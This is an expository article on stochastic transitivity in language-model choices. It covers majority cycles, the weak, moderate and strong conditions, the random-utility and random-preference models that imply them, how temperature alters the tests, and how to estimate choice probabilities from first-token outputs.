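# Stochastic transitivity in language-model choices and what majority voting recovers

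## Repeated choices, preferences and orderings

A person who faces the same two options many times will often choose one of them on most occasions and the other on the rest. Such choices are stochastically transitive if someone who usually chooses A over B, and B over C, also usually chooses A over C. Psychologists and economists developed the idea for people, but it applies just as well to language models, whose answers also vary when they get the same either-or question many times.

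Researchers now ask language models long series of either-or questions, on subjects from moral dilemmas to jokes, to learn what the models prefer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that this work usually produces a single ranking or a set of scores. But a ranking summarises the answers only if they reflect an ordering, and answers that vary may not reflect one.

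### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate step then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. The same prompt can produce different text on different occasions even though the model has not changed. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, attribute this variation to the drawing step. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that sometimes follows the word "Harry" with "Potter" and sometimes with "Truman", with frequencies that depend on probabilities already set by training.

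Temperature controls how closely the draw follows the computed probabilities. Users can remove most of the randomness by setting it to zero, so that the system always picks the most likely token. Commercial services can still return different answers at this setting, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

One answer is weak evidence about a model, so researchers should study the whole distribution of answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) gives a straightforward way to do this, which is to pick a model, fix the prompt and settings, run the task many times, and record how often each answer comes up.

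For an either-or question, a single number describes the distribution. Suppose an employer with one interview slot asks a model which of two applicants to invite. There are three applicants, A, B and C, and so three possible pairs. The choice probability p(A,B) is the probability that the model picks A when offered A and B, under a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. If the model picks A in 70 runs out of 100, the estimate of p(A,B) is 0.7, and since the model has to name one of the two, the estimate of p(B,A) is 0.3. If the employer rewords the question or lists B before A, the new prompt has its own choice probability, which may or may not be close to the old one.

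### Majorities, orderings and cycles

A beats B when p(A,B) is above one half. The majority relation is the set of winners, one for each pair. The two invented cases below differ in a single number.

| | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered case | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | A beats B, B beats C, A beats C |
| Cyclic case | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

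In the ordered case, the applicants can be ordered A, B, C so that each one beats everyone later in the order. In the cyclic case no such ordering exists, because whoever is placed first loses to someone later. Each of the three probabilities looks normal on its own, so an employer who looked at only one pair would not notice the cycle.

Transitivity rules out cycles by requiring that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, whichever options the letters stand for. Three options with no ties have eight possible patterns of pairwise winners, of which six are orderings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

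### What a cycle costs

The immediate loss is the utility function. A utility function, in the thin sense that matters here, assigns each option a number so that the option with the higher number is always the preferred one. In the cyclic case A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which no three numbers can manage. In the ordered case it is easy. Give each applicant the number of rivals that he or she beats, and the utilities are 2, 1 and 0. (Try this on the cycle and everybody gets 1.)

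These numbers represent only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that any transformation that keeps the order keeps the representation, so utilities of 100, 7 and 3 would do equally well. Such a representation also requires completeness, meaning that the chooser can compare every pair. Either-or questions force completeness because they don't allow "neither" or "no preference" as an answer, so the remaining requirement is transitivity.

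A cycle also makes the winner depend on the order of comparison. Suppose the employer compares two applicants, then compares the winner with the third. The applicant who enters last always gets the interview. If A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C are first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C are first, C wins and then loses to B. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this dependence on order an undesirable property of a decision rule.

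A money pump exploits an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts out owning A. It will pay a little each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it with A again and less money. An agent that foresees the whole series will turn down one of the swaps in this simple version, but *Money-Pump Arguments* constructs other series of offers that cost even a far-sighted agent money.

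Philosophers disagree about how much intransitivity should count against a chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls transitivity controversial and lists counterexamples. One is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, yet the same drinker may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Even if such preferences are reasonable, they can't be written down as a ranking, because a ranking requires transitivity.

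### Variable answers and inconsistent preferences

Logicians define transitivity for fixed preferences, where a chooser either prefers A to B or does not. Tversky observed that people who face the same pair repeatedly sometimes pick one option and sometimes the other, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. Tversky therefore proposed that a person prefers A to B if that person picks A more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on probabilities, now called weak stochastic transitivity, the mildest of three grades.

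Under that definition, variable answers alone do not show inconsistent preferences. In the ordered case, suppose the employer asks about each pair exactly once and the three answers are independent. The probability of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2, and the probability of the reverse cycle is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8. The total is 0.18, so nearly one round of questions in five produces a cycle even though the model's majority choices form a consistent ordering.

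A single pass through the pairs also fails in the other direction. In the cyclic case, the same calculation gives a 0.33 probability of a cycle, so two passes in three produce a ranking even though the model's majority choices form a cycle. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle one time in four. A single pass is therefore almost useless for telling these cases apart, and we learn very little from one circular set of answers.

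A cycle in the choice probabilities themselves must come from something other than occasional errors around a single ordering. If a chooser has one ordering and errs less than half the time on every pair, the more probable choice in each pair agrees with that ordering, so the majorities cannot form a cycle. Taking more samples makes this agreement clearer.

Tversky described a sensible-sounding rule that produces a cycle of choices even when it is applied without error. An employer considers intelligence far more important than experience, but knows that test scores are not fully reliable. The employer therefore chooses the applicant with the higher score only when the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise chooses the more experienced one. Suppose A scores 106 and has six years of experience, B scores 109 and has four, and C scores 112 and has two. A and B differ by only 3 points,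 so the employer chooses A, who has more experience. The employer chooses B over C for the same reason. But C scores 6 points higher than A, so the employer chooses C over A.

People do choose like this, at least some of the time. In Tversky's experiments, students chose between gambles whose prizes fell in small steps as the odds of winning rose. One student reported taking the bigger prize when two gambles were close together and the better odds when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Tversky declined to call such behaviour irrational. Such a shortcut saves effort and may work well in most situations, and he had deliberately chosen the gambles to find where it fails.

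A majority cycle does not show that the chooser's preferences are cyclic, and this is the main objection to Tversky's approach. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. These two-thirds majorities form a cycle because the adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Next to the alumni center, the ranking from nearest to farthest is alumni center, library, coffee shop. Next to the library, it is library, coffee shop, alumni center. Next to the coffee shop, it is coffee shop, alumni center, library. Every choice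 follows a transitive ordering, and the cycle appears only in the totals across days.

Voting theorists have known this pattern since the eighteenth century as Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters with sensible rankings produce majorities that form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that researchers must distinguish two kinds of inconsistency: preferences may vary over time, or they may break the rules of logic at a given time. A tally of majorities can make the first look like the second. They are right that a cycle doesn't show that the chooser's preferences were illogical at any one moment, but the student still cannot write down one ranking of meeting places that matches the majorities.

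### One answer, the majority and the fitted score

Much confusion about what a language model "prefers" comes from running together the single answer, the majority and the fitted utility function.

A user who asks once gets one sampled answer. In both invented cases, three in ten users who ask about A and B will be told to interview B. The majority answer is a property of the distribution, and a user can find it only by asking many times and counting the answers. Chawla and colleagues warn that a summary of many answers can make a model look settled while individual users get meaningfully different advice.

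A fitted utility function is a further step away from anything the model produced. It comes from running a procedure on the counts for all the pairs that returns one number per option. The crudest such procedure averages each option's share of the choices over its rivals. In the ordered case this gives A 0.75, B 0.45 and C 0.30, which agrees with the majorities. In the cyclic case it gives C 0.55, A 0.50 and B 0.45, which ranks C first and B last even though B beats C six times in ten. Better procedures exist, but any method that returns one number per option will order the options even when the majorities form a cycle, and the cycle can't be detected from the scores alone.

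Transitivity can be studied without taking a view on whether language models want things. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) treat it as a question of measurement, about what kind of function can describe a model's answers well, and say they are not trying to uncover a thought process behind those answers. Wasson and colleagues caution that choices that form an ordering may still come from a process that gives no weight to what the options are about.

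Two questions remain for any collection of such choices. The first is whether a majority ordering exists for the given model, options and prompt. The second is whether a fitted utility function matches how often the model picks each option, or whether the fitting method imposed an order that the choices lack.

Even when a model's majority choices form an ordering, a utility function that predicts every winner correctly can be badly wrong about how often each one wins. Suppose one model picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.51 each time, and another does so with probability 0.99. Both have the ordering A, B, C, and the utilities 2, 1 and 0 represent both. Regenwetter and colleagues criticize the majority approach for treating a probability barely over one half the same as certainty. Fitted utility functions usually include a rule that turns the gap between two scores into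 a choice probability, so they involve a much stronger claim than an ordering does.

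## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity and the models that imply them

Majorities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same ordering, so a test that looks only at who wins can't tell them apart. The stricter forms of stochastic transitivity also take account of how large the majorities are. All three forms begin with a chooser who picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. They differ in how often the chooser must then pick A over C:

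- Weak stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) is at least the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

Each condition must hold for every three options in the set, whichever of them we label A, B and C. If an employer's model picks applicant A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.6, then p(A,C) must be at least 0.5 for the weak condition, 0.6 for the moderate one and 0.7 for the strong one. In the earlier table of applicants, p(A,C) was 0.8 in the ordered case, which meets all three conditions, and 0.3 in the cyclic case, which meets none. The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one.

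The weak and moderate conditions can both be stated using a threshold from one half to one. If the chooser picks A over B and B over C each with at least that probability, it must also pick A over C with at least that probability. The weak condition requires this at a threshold of one half, and the moderate condition requires it at every threshold in the range. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) defines versions at 0.75 and 0.9 for language models, because a computed probability of 0.9 is much less ambiguous than one near chance.

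### The weak condition and the majority relation

When no pair is tied, weak stochastic transitivity is equivalent to transitivity of the majority relation. An option chosen over another at least half the time is then chosen more than half the time, and so beats it. The condition becomes "if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C".

The weak condition makes the majority relation transitive, even when ties are possible. Suppose the condition holds, A beats B, and B beats C. Then p(A,C) is at least one half, so we only need to rule out a tie between A and C. If they tied, the chooser would pick C over A half the time and A over B more than half the time, so by the weak condition it would pick C over B at least half the time. That contradicts B beating C, so A beats C.

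If there are ties, the majority relation can be transitive even when the weak condition fails. Suppose the drinker in the sugar example has three cups of coffee and is split evenly between neighbouring cups, but usually picks the first over the third. The majority relation is transitive because only one cup beats another. The weak condition fails because the third cup ties with the second and the second ties with the first, which would require the drinker to pick the third over the first at least half the time. The weak condition holds if and only if the relation "beats or ties" is transitive. In that case there is a utility function that gives A at least as high a number as B exactly when p(A,B) is at least one half.

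To test weak stochastic transitivity, it is enough to check every set of three options, however many options there are. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument reduces longer cycles to cycles of three, provided there are no ties. Five applicants form ten triples and ten pairs. The ten pairs allow 1,024 patterns of winners, of which only 120 are orderings. A chooser with no ordering is therefore unlikely to meet the weak condition by luck once there are more than a few options.

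### Equal noise and the strong condition

In a random-utility model, answers vary because the utilities being compared are drawn at random for each choice. The most common kind is the score-plus-noise model, in which each option has a fixed score. Each choice adds random noise to the scores, and the chooser picks the option with the higher total.

If the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, the strong condition follows in a few steps. The chooser picks A over B when the noise on B exceeds the noise on A by less than A's lead in score. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, and its distribution is the same for every pair of options. So the choice probability depends only on the gap between the scores:

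p(A,B) = F(s(A) − s(B))

Here s is the score, and F is a function that never decreases as the score gap widens and satisfies F(−x) = 1 − F(x). The option with the higher score wins more than half the time. If A wins at least half the time against B, and B does against C, then s(A) ≥ s(B) ≥ s(C), and the gap from A to C is at least as wide as the gap from A to B or from B to C. So p(A,C) is at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C).

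The models differ in the shape of F. The Thurstone model has normally distributed noise, and if every option has the same variance, F is the familiar normal curve. The Bradley-Terry (Luce) model arises from noise with a lopsided bell shape called the Gumbel distribution, as Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, explain. Its formula is

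p(A,B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

where v is a positive strength whose logarithm is the score. The odds of A over B are then v(A)/v(B), which means that odds multiply along a chain. In the applicant example, p(A,B) = 0.7 gives odds of 7/3 and p(B,C) = 0.6 gives odds of 3/2. The odds of A over C must be 3.5, so p(A,C) must be 0.78. The strong condition would have accepted anything from 0.7 upwards. The ordered case, with its 0.8, meets the strong condition but is not quite a Bradley-Terry model.

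The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave an equivalent condition for the Bradley-Terry formula. If no probability is zero, the formula holds exactly when, for every three options, a single pass through the pairs is as likely to produce a cycle in one direction as in the other. In the ordered case the two cycles had probabilities of 0.084 and 0.096, so the condition again narrowly fails.

Models based on score gaps, even with a freely chosen F, cover only part of what the strong condition allows. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a buyer comparing four cars that run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Their comfort decreases in the same order. The buyer always takes the more economical car if it leads by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise goes by comfort, with some noise. The buyer picks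 car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time. These probabilities fit the strong condition, but no set of scores can produce them. The first two would make the gap from 1 to 2 wider than the gap from 3 to 4. Adding the gap from 2 to 3 to both would then make the gap from 1 to 3 wider than the gap from 2 to 4, but the last two probabilities require it to be narrower. Nearly the same rule led Tversky's employer into a cycle, but it causes none here because fuel economy and comfort rank the cars identically.

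The strong condition is often too strict. In an example that goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and is then offered a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child always picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, and is split evenly between the plain one and the pony. The strong condition would then require the child to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, though nobody expects a bell to make that much difference.

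*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) collects real cases of the same kind. In one experiment, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. Of three rectangles, one was slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the largest 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a very different shape. They split evenly between the two smaller ones. Female túngara frogs chose between recorded mating calls, picking B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84% and B over C in 69%. Both sets of figures violate the strong condition but satisfy the moderate one.

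Other evidence is more favorable to strong transitivity. Shah and colleagues quote a study of choices that soundly rejected the usual formulas for F but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". The results probably differ because the options differ. The clear failures come from sets that contain two very similar options and a third that is hard to compare with either. A researcher can easily build such a set by accident, for instance by including two rewordings of one outcome.

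### Unequal noise and He and Natenzon's theorem

Now let the noise differ between options. Suppose applicants A and B sent full applications and C sent half a page, so that assessments of C swing widely. Give the three scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and independent normal noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. This is a Thurstone model with unequal variances. The probability of picking one option over another is the normal curve's value at the score gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference in noise, which is the square root of the sum of the two variances:

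| Pair | Score gap | Standard deviation of the difference | Ratio | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 0.9998 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C with probability 0.9998. A's lead over C is twice its lead over B, but the noise on C is too large for A to win that often. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires a probability of only 0.60, which the model satisfies.

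No choice of variances can break the moderate condition, because standard deviations of differences behave like distances. The direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. A's lead over C is the sum of the two smaller leads, and the noise that it has to overcome is at most the sum of the two smaller noises. So the ratio for A and C is at least

(lead of A over B + lead of B over C) / (noise for A and B + noise for B and C)

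and a fraction formed in this way always lies between the two fractions that went into it. The ratio for A and C therefore can't be lower than the smaller of the other two. The argument also works if the noise terms are correlated.

Nothing in that argument depends on the normal curve. The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, keeps only what the argument uses:

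p(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B))

Here u is a utility function, F is a strictly increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and d is a distance that measures how different the two options are or how hard they are to compare. Economists' nested logit models and Tversky's later elimination-by-aspects model are special cases.

He and Natenzon prove that this formula describes a finite set of choice probabilities if and only if the probabilities are moderately transitive. Their version of the condition is slightly stricter than the usual one: p(A,C) must be greater than the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), unless all three are equal. The usual definition also allows p(A,C) to equal the smaller of the two when the other is larger, as when p(A,B) is 0.8 and both p(B,C) and p(A,C) are 0.6. No finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions.

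The argument about ratios proves one half of the result. For the other half, He and Natenzon build the model from any moderately transitive probabilities. They use each option's position in the majority ordering as its utility. They give each pair a distance equal to its utility gap times a factor that grows as the choice gets closer to even, so lopsided choices get short distances. A large constant in the formula makes nearly every route through a third option longer than the direct distance between two options. The indirect route might be shorter only when the third option ranks between the other two, and in that case the moderate condition ensures that it isn't.

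If d can be any positive number for each pair, even if it violates the triangle inequality, the formula fits all weakly transitive probabilities and no others. The weak and moderate conditions therefore differ only in whether difficulty of comparison behaves like a distance. The choices don't determine u, d and F uniquely, but they do determine the order of the utilities and sometimes the order of the distances. In the half-page example, A beats B far more reliably than it beats C, which is enough to show that A is nearer to B than to C.

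The moderate condition is considerably more informative than the weak one. If a chooser picks A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, picking A over C just 51% of the time satisfies the weak condition, but the moderate condition requires at least 95%. He and Natenzon count the ways of ranking the majorities by size that each condition allows. With three options, the moderate condition allows two thirds of the rankings that the weak condition allows. With four options it allows less than a quarter, and with five less than one in seventeen.

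Shah and colleagues show that, with a single observed choice for each pair, assuming the moderate condition leaves the worst-case estimation error almost as large as assuming nothing, whereas under the strong condition the error shrinks as the number of options grows. The moderate condition can help predict an unseen pair if the researcher already knows the related probabilities well, but it can't make up for too few samples.

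### Independent noise that produces a cycle

Cycles can occur even when noise is independent. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hązła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known example with three three-faced dice, numbered 2, 4, 9 for A, 1, 6, 8 for B and 3, 5, 7 for C. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's faces, so A beats B in five of the nine equally likely outcomes. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

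Each die averages 5, so this is a score-plus-noise model in which every option has a score of 5. A's noise is −3, −1 or 4, B's is −4, 1 or 3, and C's is −2, 0 or 2. The options differ only in the shape of their noise, which is enough to produce a cycle. The cycle requires the lopsided noise on A and B, because if every option's noise were independent and symmetric around zero, the option with the higher score would win at least half the time, and apart from ties no cycle could arise. Normal noise is symmetric, which is why unequal variances alone never led to a cycle.

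Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, cite a proof that with three independent draws, the weakest of the three majorities in such a cycle can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. They also show that a chooser who makes fresh draws for every comparison has at most an 8/27 chance, about 30%, of producing a cycle in a single pass through the three pairs. Coin flips have a 25% chance, so even the best-designed dice don't produce cycles much more often.

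Dice-like options can produce cycles in people's choices as well as in arithmetic. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed simple lotteries modeled on such dice and offered them to people in pairs. A cycle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations based on noisy transitive preferences.

### Orderings drawn at random

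In a random-preference model, the chooser makes each choice by drawing a complete ordering of the options at random from a set of orderings and following it. For example, the adviser who always walked to the nearest meeting place follows the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, which gives Condorcet's cycle with majorities of 2/3.

A chooser who switches between rankings can also produce the invented cyclic case of the three applicants. Its probabilities were 0.7 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for C over A, which are exactly what results when the chooser follows ABC 30% of the time, BCA 30% and CAB 40%.

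Mixtures of orderings don't usually cycle, though. Hązła and colleagues describe the standard calculation from voting theory, in which each of many voters draws one of the six orderings of three options at random. About 9% of these elections end in a cycle, rising to 25% of those in which all three pairwise votes are nearly tied. Adding options makes it less likely that one of them beats all the others, and with ten options this happens in only about half of elections.

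Random-preference models do constrain the choice probabilities. No ordering can put A above B, B above C and C above A at once, so each ordering satisfies at most two of the three. Averaging over the orderings gives p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2. Since p(C,A) is 1 − p(A,C), this becomes the triangle inequality:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

Relabelling the options gives each triple a second inequality, for cycles in the other direction, so five options have 20 inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that for up to five options the inequalities completely characterise random-preference models, so if the probabilities satisfy them all, some mixture of orderings produces those probabilities. For six or more options, every mixture still satisfies the inequalities, but probabilities that satisfy them may not come from any mixture.

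The inequality applies to every random-utility model in which the draws never tie, because sorting the drawn utilities gives an ordering of the options. As far as pairwise probabilities go, the dice and all the score-plus-noise models are therefore random-preference models too.

Neither the weak condition nor the triangle inequality implies the other. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 1 and p(A,C) is 0.6, the weak condition holds, but the left side of the inequality is 1.4, above the limit of 1. If every ordering puts A above B and B above C, then every ordering puts A above C, so p(A,C) would have to be 1. Regenwetter and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a second adviser picks the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third 70% of the time. This adviser looks more sensible than the one with the cycle, but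 no mix of orderings can produce these percentages. At most 10% of the adviser's orderings can reverse the first pair and at most 10% the second, so at least 80% must put the first place above the third.

Now suppose the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The majorities form a cycle, so the weak condition fails. The triangle inequality still holds, since its left side is 0.8, and so does the inequality for the other direction. A mixture gives these probabilities if it picks one of Condorcet's three orderings at random 60% of the time and one of all six at random the rest of the time.

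The moderate condition implies the triangle inequality. Violating the inequality would require p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) to add up to more than 2, so at least two of them would have to be above one half. We can label these p(A,B) and p(B,C). The moderate condition makes p(A,C) at least as large as the smaller of the two, so p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) is at most the larger, which can't exceed 1. So for up to five options, a random-preference model can reproduce any moderately transitive choices.

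This stops being true at six options. He and Natenzon give an example with options A to F, in which the chooser always picks A and B over C, D over E and F, A over F, and B over E. With one choice of the remaining probabilities, the chooser also picks C over D with probability 0.52, and F over B and E over A with probability 0.44 each. These probabilities are moderately transitive. But an ordering with C above D must rank B, C, D, F in that order and A, C, D, E in that order, so it can't put F above B or E above A. An ordering with F above B must rank A, F, B, E in that order, so it can't put E above A. At most one of the three can be true in any ordering, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.40.

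The table shows which conditions each model always meets, with an example of the probabilities it can produce.

| Model | Always satisfies | Can violate | p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Strong, moderate, weak, triangle inequality | None of these | 0.70, 0.60, 0.78 |
| Thurstone, equal variances and independent noise | Strong, moderate, weak, triangle inequality | None of these | 0.70, 0.60, 0.78 |
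| Thurstone, unequal variances | Moderate, weak, triangle inequality | Strong | 0.9998, 0.60, 0.69 |
| Moderate utility | Moderate, weak, triangle inequality | Strong | 0.85, 0.50, 0.67 |
| Any utility ordering, with difficulty set freely for each pair | Weak | Strong, moderate, triangle inequality | 1, 1, 0.6 |
| Score plus independent noise of any shape | Triangle inequality | Strong, moderate, weak | 5/9, 5/9, 4/9 |
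| Random preference | Triangle inequality | Strong, moderate, weak | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |

A single set of figures can fit several rows. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reports an experiment with snacks in which people as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. This breaks the strong condition and meets the moderate one, so perhaps chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But a group in which everybody has a fixed ranking and never wavers would also produce these figures, if 58% rank KitKat first and fruit last, 39% rank fruit first, and 3% put fruit between the two chocolates. (Of the 39%, a little over half prefer KitKat to M&M's.)

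### Tversky's test and the objection to it

Tversky took the weak condition as the test of whether a person's preferences are transitive. Occasional errors around one ordering can't violate it, so Tversky wrote that violations "cannot be attributable to inconsistency alone". In the main gamble experiment, eight students chose between five gambles, seeing each pair 20 times over five weeks. Tversky had picked these students from 18 volunteers because they showed signs of the expected pattern in a preliminary session. The majority choices of six of the eight violated the weak condition, and every violation went in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random errors should have gone both ways.

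Regenwetter and colleagues reply with the example of the walking adviser, whose preferences are transitive at every moment but who fails Tversky's test. They propose testing the random-preference model instead, which for sets of up to five options means testing the triangle inequality.

They also object that the weak condition requires more than transitivity. With five options and forced choices, in practice the majorities must match one of 120 strict orderings. If a person may also be indifferent between options or unable to compare them, there are about a thousand times as many transitive patterns. Some of Tversky's gambles were so alike that indifference would have been reasonable, but the students had to pick one each time. It also seems strained to treat a person's less common choices as errors when they make up nearly half the trials.

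The triangle inequalities are harder to satisfy overall than the weak condition. If all combinations of the three probabilities for a triple were equally likely, 3/4 would satisfy the weak condition, 2/3 the triangle inequalities, 1/2 the moderate condition and 1/4 the strong condition. The weak condition and the triangle inequalities give different results for one combination in six, and three quarters of those combinations satisfy the weak condition but violate the triangle inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues nevertheless found that most existing data passed. Of the 107 data sets they reanalysed, each combining choices from many people, only four violated the random-preference model by a statistically significant margin, which is about what chance would produce.

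But passing the random-preference test doesn't show that the chooser has any orderings. Rubinstein and Segal point out that a person who samples one possible outcome of each option and picks the option with the better outcome may rarely cycle, even though they use no preference relation. The three dice and a chooser who flips a coin for every choice both satisfy the triangle inequality.

The weak condition tests whether one ranking agrees with the model's usual choices, while the random-preference test checks whether each separate answer could have followed some ordering. Wasson and colleagues apply both to language models because they answer different questions. They add a stricter version of the weak condition, in which a single ordering must match at least nine choices in ten on every pair. They suggest it for high-stakes settings governed by protocol, where a system should apply one ordering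 consistently. For a system with many users, they think a mixture of acceptable moral orderings may be the better target.

### Stretching and compressing the probabilities

The two kinds of test are also affected differently when something makes all the choices more or less decisive. Suppose we replace every choice probability p by h(p), where h is any strictly increasing function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself with h(1 − p) = 1 − h(p). Then the new probabilities satisfy each of the weak, moderate and strong conditions exactly when the old ones did.

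Setting p to one half gives h(1/2) = 1/2. Because h is strictly increasing, it keeps the probabilities in the same order and on the same side of one half, so the majority relation does not change. The three conditions depend only on comparisons between probabilities and comparisons with one half, so h preserves them. It may not preserve the triangle inequality, which adds and subtracts probabilities, because h does not preserve sums.

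Temperature is such a function when a language model answers with a single token and the researcher counts only the two permitted answers. Moving from a temperature of 1 to a temperature of T raises the odds of each choice to the power 1/T:

h(p) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Changing the temperature can change whether a mixture of orderings fits the choice probabilities. The probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 form a cycle that a mixture of orderings can produce. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 turns odds of 1.5 into 2.25, and the probabilities become 0.69, 0.69 and 0.31. The left side of the triangle inequality rises from 0.8 to 1.08, above the limit of 1, so no mixture fits, although the cycle is unchanged. Si's example of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 satisfies the weak condition but fails the triangle inequality, with a left side of 1.2. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.75, 0.75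 and 0.55, the left side falls to 0.95, and a mixture fits. A Bradley-Terry model remains one at any temperature T, with every score divided by T.

Song and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 for 20 language models choosing between gambles. The number of cases that met the weak condition did not change systematically. The number that fitted a random-preference model rose from an average of 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30, which they attributed to probabilities moving towards one half rather than to more coherent preferences. But they averaged each pair's probabilities over the two presentation orders before testing. Stretching two probabilities and then averaging them does not generally give the same result as averaging them first, so the lemma does not guarantee that their counts for the weak condition would stay exactly the same.

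## Getting choice probabilities from a language model

A psychologist has to estimate a person's choice probabilities by asking the same question many times. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before the system draws one, so a researcher can either read p(A,B) directly or sample many answers and count them. The two results can differ, mainly because a model that reasons before it answers may change its choice while reasoning.

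### Reading the first token

The direct method needs a prompt that can be answered in one token. Wasson and colleagues showed models two situations numbered 1 and 2, asked which was morally worse, and told them to reply with only a number. They took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" without sampling a reply, and divided each by the sum of the two. If the employer's model gives "1" a probability of 0.63, "2" a probability of 0.27 and all other tokens a combined 0.10, then the first-listed applicant's choice probability is 0.63/0.90, or 0.7. This method needs only one query per pair and has no sampling error.

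Dividing by the sum of the two labels' probabilities ignores all other tokens, so it matters how much probability those tokens had. Wasson and colleagues found that the two labels together had 98.4% of the probability for Llama 4 and 99.99% for GPT-5.2. A much lower total would suggest that the model was about to refuse, or to open with words such as "My answer is". *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes two possible remedies. One lets the model output only the permitted labels, and the other supplies the opening words of the answer and reads the token after them. When both labels are single tokens, the first remedy gives exactly the same number as dividing by their sum, so it also hides a likely refusal.

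*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities were a poor match for the written answers of instruction-tuned models, especially on sensitive topics where refusals are likely. In *Look at the Text* (2024), one small Gemma model scored 30.2% on a multiple-choice exam when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its text, though a Mistral model scored about 53% both ways. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), however, found that first-token probabilities closely tracked repeated answers to survey questions with fixed options. A mismatch is unlikely when the two labels take nearly all the probability, because the first token is then the answer.

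Reasoning is a bigger problem. The first token comes before any reasoning, so Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models they tested. They acknowledge that a model may reach a different conclusion when it elaborates first. Their figures therefore describe answers given without reasoning, and measuring what a reasoning model usually recommends requires another method.

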